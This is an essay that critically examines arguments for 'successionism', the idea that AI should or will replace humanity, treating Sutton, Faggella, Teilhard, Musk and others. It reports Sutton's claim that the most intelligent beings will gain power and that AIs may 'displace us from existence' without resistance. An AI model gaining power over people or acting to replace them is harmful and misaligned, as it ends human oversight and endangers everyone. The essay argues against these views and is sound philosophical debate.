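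Indifference to human replacement needs only one claim about value, either that only the amount of welfare matters or that only effects on particular individuals matter. Someone who wants to act on that indifference also has to expect that living people will lose little and that their successors will be able to feel. No discovery about the Earth's position supports any of these claims.

### Sutton's four steps

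Richard Sutton's case begins with power rather than welfare. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession is inevitable. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

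Sutton's point about government is less secure than he suggests. Countries with no common government agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did. Intelligence is also only loosely linked to power, since physicists rarely run countries. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that when Sutton spoke in Toronto in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That claim is hard to reconcile with the moa of New Zealand, which people hunted to extinction within a few centuries of arriving. But chimpanzees have survived so far with hardly any power. Even if Sutton is right on all four points, he has shown only that AI or augmented humans will be in charge. Human replacement also requires that ordinary humans then die out.

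Sutton considers that possibility. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and concludes from this that people should embrace it with courage and pride. That conclusion needs further support, because inevitability by itself is no reason for pride.

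He gave Patel a fuller reason, which he described as taking "the point of view of the universe". In his account, the universe has had four great stages. It began as dust, which formed stars. The stars made planets, some planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which means that they can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. We can have clever children, but we can't explain their cleverness. Sutton expects future designers, many of them AIs, to understand the minds they build and so be able to change them in new ways and much faster. (Engineers produce present AI systems largely by training them and understand only part of what results, so for now these systems have something in common with children.)

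Patel pressed Sutton on what people should want from the change. Sutton said it was our choice whether to see AIs as offspring or to be horrified by them. Patel answered that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, because the Nazis were human, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton warned against feeling entitled, and asked how much control "a particular species on a particular planet" should have over the future. This question restates the decentering argument, which counts equally against designed minds because they will also start out on this planet.

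At the end of the conversation, Sutton said that any change should be voluntary. This is to his credit, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, because if people are free to refuse succession, it may not happen.

### A direction, a flame and a purpose

Anyone who says that science has removed humanity's central purpose should be careful about claiming that the universe has a next step. Sutton's stages describe a very small part of the universe. Most ordinary matter has never become part of a star, and astronomers have found no life on any other planet. His account also places our generation at one of three transitions in nearly 14 billion years. If the present were a random moment, the chance of it falling in the same century as one of those transitions would be about 1 in 46 million, which should trouble a strict believer in the Copernican principle. Sutton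 could borrow Carter's answer that only beings close to building AI would be discussing the matter, but he would then be accepting that our position is unusual.

The idea that the cosmos is progressing towards superior minds is older than computers. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, as Moynihan describes him in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, saw all of history as a rise towards more complex intelligence. Teilhard thought this would eventually require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind", and compared the posthuman to a tumour that grows out of humanity and pushes it aside. Moynihan traces such hopes to older religious ideas that link perfection with extinction. He also thinks the "nowhere-centered" standpoint from which people judge the whole history of the cosmos resembles that of an all-knowing God.

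Moynihan doesn't treat this ancestry as a refutation. He follows the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who argued in 1964 that people overstretch modern ideas such as progress to answer questions religion taught them to ask, but that the ideas themselves are not simply stolen from religion. Moynihan admits that he may have overstretched ideas in this way himself in the last part of *X-risk*, where he wrote about cosmic imperatives.

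Some successionists barely hide the religious element in their views. According to Vox, Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, calls it a "meta-religion" and speaks of "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Elon Musk, who calls himself pro-human, has posted that humanity increasingly looks like "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* takes the remark to mean that our purpose is to produce superintelligent AI, but Musk may have meant it only as a gloomy prediction.

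Nature can have a direction without having a purpose. *Evolutionary Success* (2023) describes Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon's "zero-force evolutionary law", which says that diversity and complexity tend to increase in evolution even without natural selection. A row of identical fence posts becomes less uniform in much the same way, as one cracks and another grows moss, without anyone intending it. Even if McShea and Brandon are right, this tendency gives nobody a duty to promote complexity, just as the tendency of things to wear out gives nobody a duty to break them.

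Daniel Faggella relies less on direction. Vox reports that at his New York symposium, he suggested that the flame of consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He contrasted these "cosmic questions" with tying our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes".

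If consciousness really is that rare, humans have much of the cosmic importance that decentering supposedly took from them, though they share it with other animals, many of which are probably conscious too. A successionist can't comfortably tell people both that they are insignificant because nothing about them is special and that they carry the most precious thing in the universe. Rarity also makes mistakes more serious. If nobody else is conscious and the successors turn out to feel nothing, replacing all those who have consciousness would end it everywhere.

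Faggella has a good answer to the first of these complaints. In *Brian Thomas Swimme*, Faggella introduces an interview with the cosmologist and summarises Swimme as holding that value doesn't centre on humans, who are one product of a much larger creative process. On this view, people matter because they are conscious, and anything else conscious matters for the same reason. Calling consciousness precious doesn't mean that the universe exists to produce it. A historian can think the only surviving copy of a poem is priceless without believing that the world was made for the poem or that the poem has to stay in its present library.

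This answer frees Faggella from the charge that he has put humans back at the centre, but it also removes the cosmic history from his argument. He is left with the claim that conscious experience is good and that more of it, or better, would be better still, which is the impersonal view of value again. The image of a flame makes that view seem more obvious than it is, because a flame looks the same on every torch, while a person's life is harder to pass on. The image also doesn't imply replacement, since a torch can light another without going out.

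### Complexity as a measure of value

Other successionists want a measure of value that doesn't depend on human feelings, and complexity is a popular choice. Schmidhuber describes the universe as moving "towards higher complexity", and brains and cities are complex. Critics object that under any precise definition of complexity, the most complex things are worthless.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros and the first million digits of π both have very low complexity, because short programs can print them. The results of a million coin tosses usually have no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain the whole list. Fewer than one string in 500 can be compressed by ten bits or more. If value were measured this way, a screen of random static would be worth more than a page of *Hamlet* stored in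 the same number of bits.

Entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system, is no better as a measure, since it is greatest when everything has dispersed into a uniform gas. Its opposite, negentropy, is greatest when everything is perfectly ordered and still at absolute zero. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a more promising measure called logical depth, roughly the time that the shortest program that produces an object takes to run. Static and rows of zeros both score low on it. But a prison camp could presumably score as high as a hospital. Complexity can also harm the things that have it. *Evolutionary Success* asks whether we should call a complex species successful if its complexity makes it prone to extinction.

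Defenders of successionism reply that they needn't maximise anything. Someone might one day know an AI that is kinder, wiser and funnier than she is, and prefer to leave the future to it for ordinary human reasons. This is a fair reply, and it doesn't depend on valuing complexity. But she might be wrong about the AI, since one that people have trained to be charming may not be kind.

The two sides have also argued about a forest. A critic imagines someone who offers to replace the trees with greener plastic ones and calls anyone who objects sentimental. Defenders answer that a plastic forest is obviously worse, and that the critic should imagine a better living one, with redwoods, glowing mushrooms and no ticks. Loggers and imported diseases have already changed most American forests greatly, so there is no special reason to think the present trees are the right ones. Many people would be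 glad to have the better forest somewhere, but that doesn't mean they would want it everywhere. Even a defender can think that variety is a reason to keep some of the old woods, which is close to Shiller's idea of token humans.

Another reply concerns who "we" are. Some people feel no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to the AIs of that time, since both would be strange to them. They aren't mistaken, but they can't expect everyone to feel the same way. Critics sometimes answer that people are entitled to want their own kind to continue without having to justify it. Defenders point out that the engineers who want to build successors could say the same, and so could the successors. This is a serious problem for anyone who bases the case for humanity on desire alone, because the strongest party's desires would then settle the matter.

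### Adding new beings without losing old ones

Many people reach successionism through what philosophers call moral circle expansion, an idea they are rightly proud of. Over the past few centuries, people have extended full moral concern to those whom earlier generations ignored or enslaved, and many now extend some of it to animals. Peter Singer made the image of a growing circle familiar with his 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. AI systems that can suffer or have interests would come next. Rifat reports Sutton's view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and that we might sometimes think of them as citizens instead of tools.

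If the machines can feel, the case for giving them moral consideration is strong, but extending it to them does not take it away from humans. Freeing the slaves did not require slaveholders' families to die out, and men kept the vote when women gained it. Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* predicts a great variety of new minds that deserve moral consideration, and concludes that we should ask how to care for each of them.

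New members can still leave existing members with much less. If 10 billion humans shared the Earth with 90 billion AIs that had equal claims to its resources, the humans' fair share would be a tenth, which might be uncomfortable but is far from nothing. But software is easy to copy, so the number of AIs could grow until the human share was too small to live on. A successionist could then say that equal concern for everyone had led to human extinction.

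Equal concern alone would not have done so. Someone would also have decided to make all those copies, knowing who already lived there. Parents who have a fourth child must feed it as well as the other three, so they have reason to consider the household budget beforehand. The need to feed the fourth never justifies letting an older child starve.

Moral circle expansion doesn't forbid a peaceful handover either. Like Singer's equal consideration of interests, it tells people how to treat whoever exists. Whether there should be more humans or more AI is a separate question, which people can ask before they create more of either.
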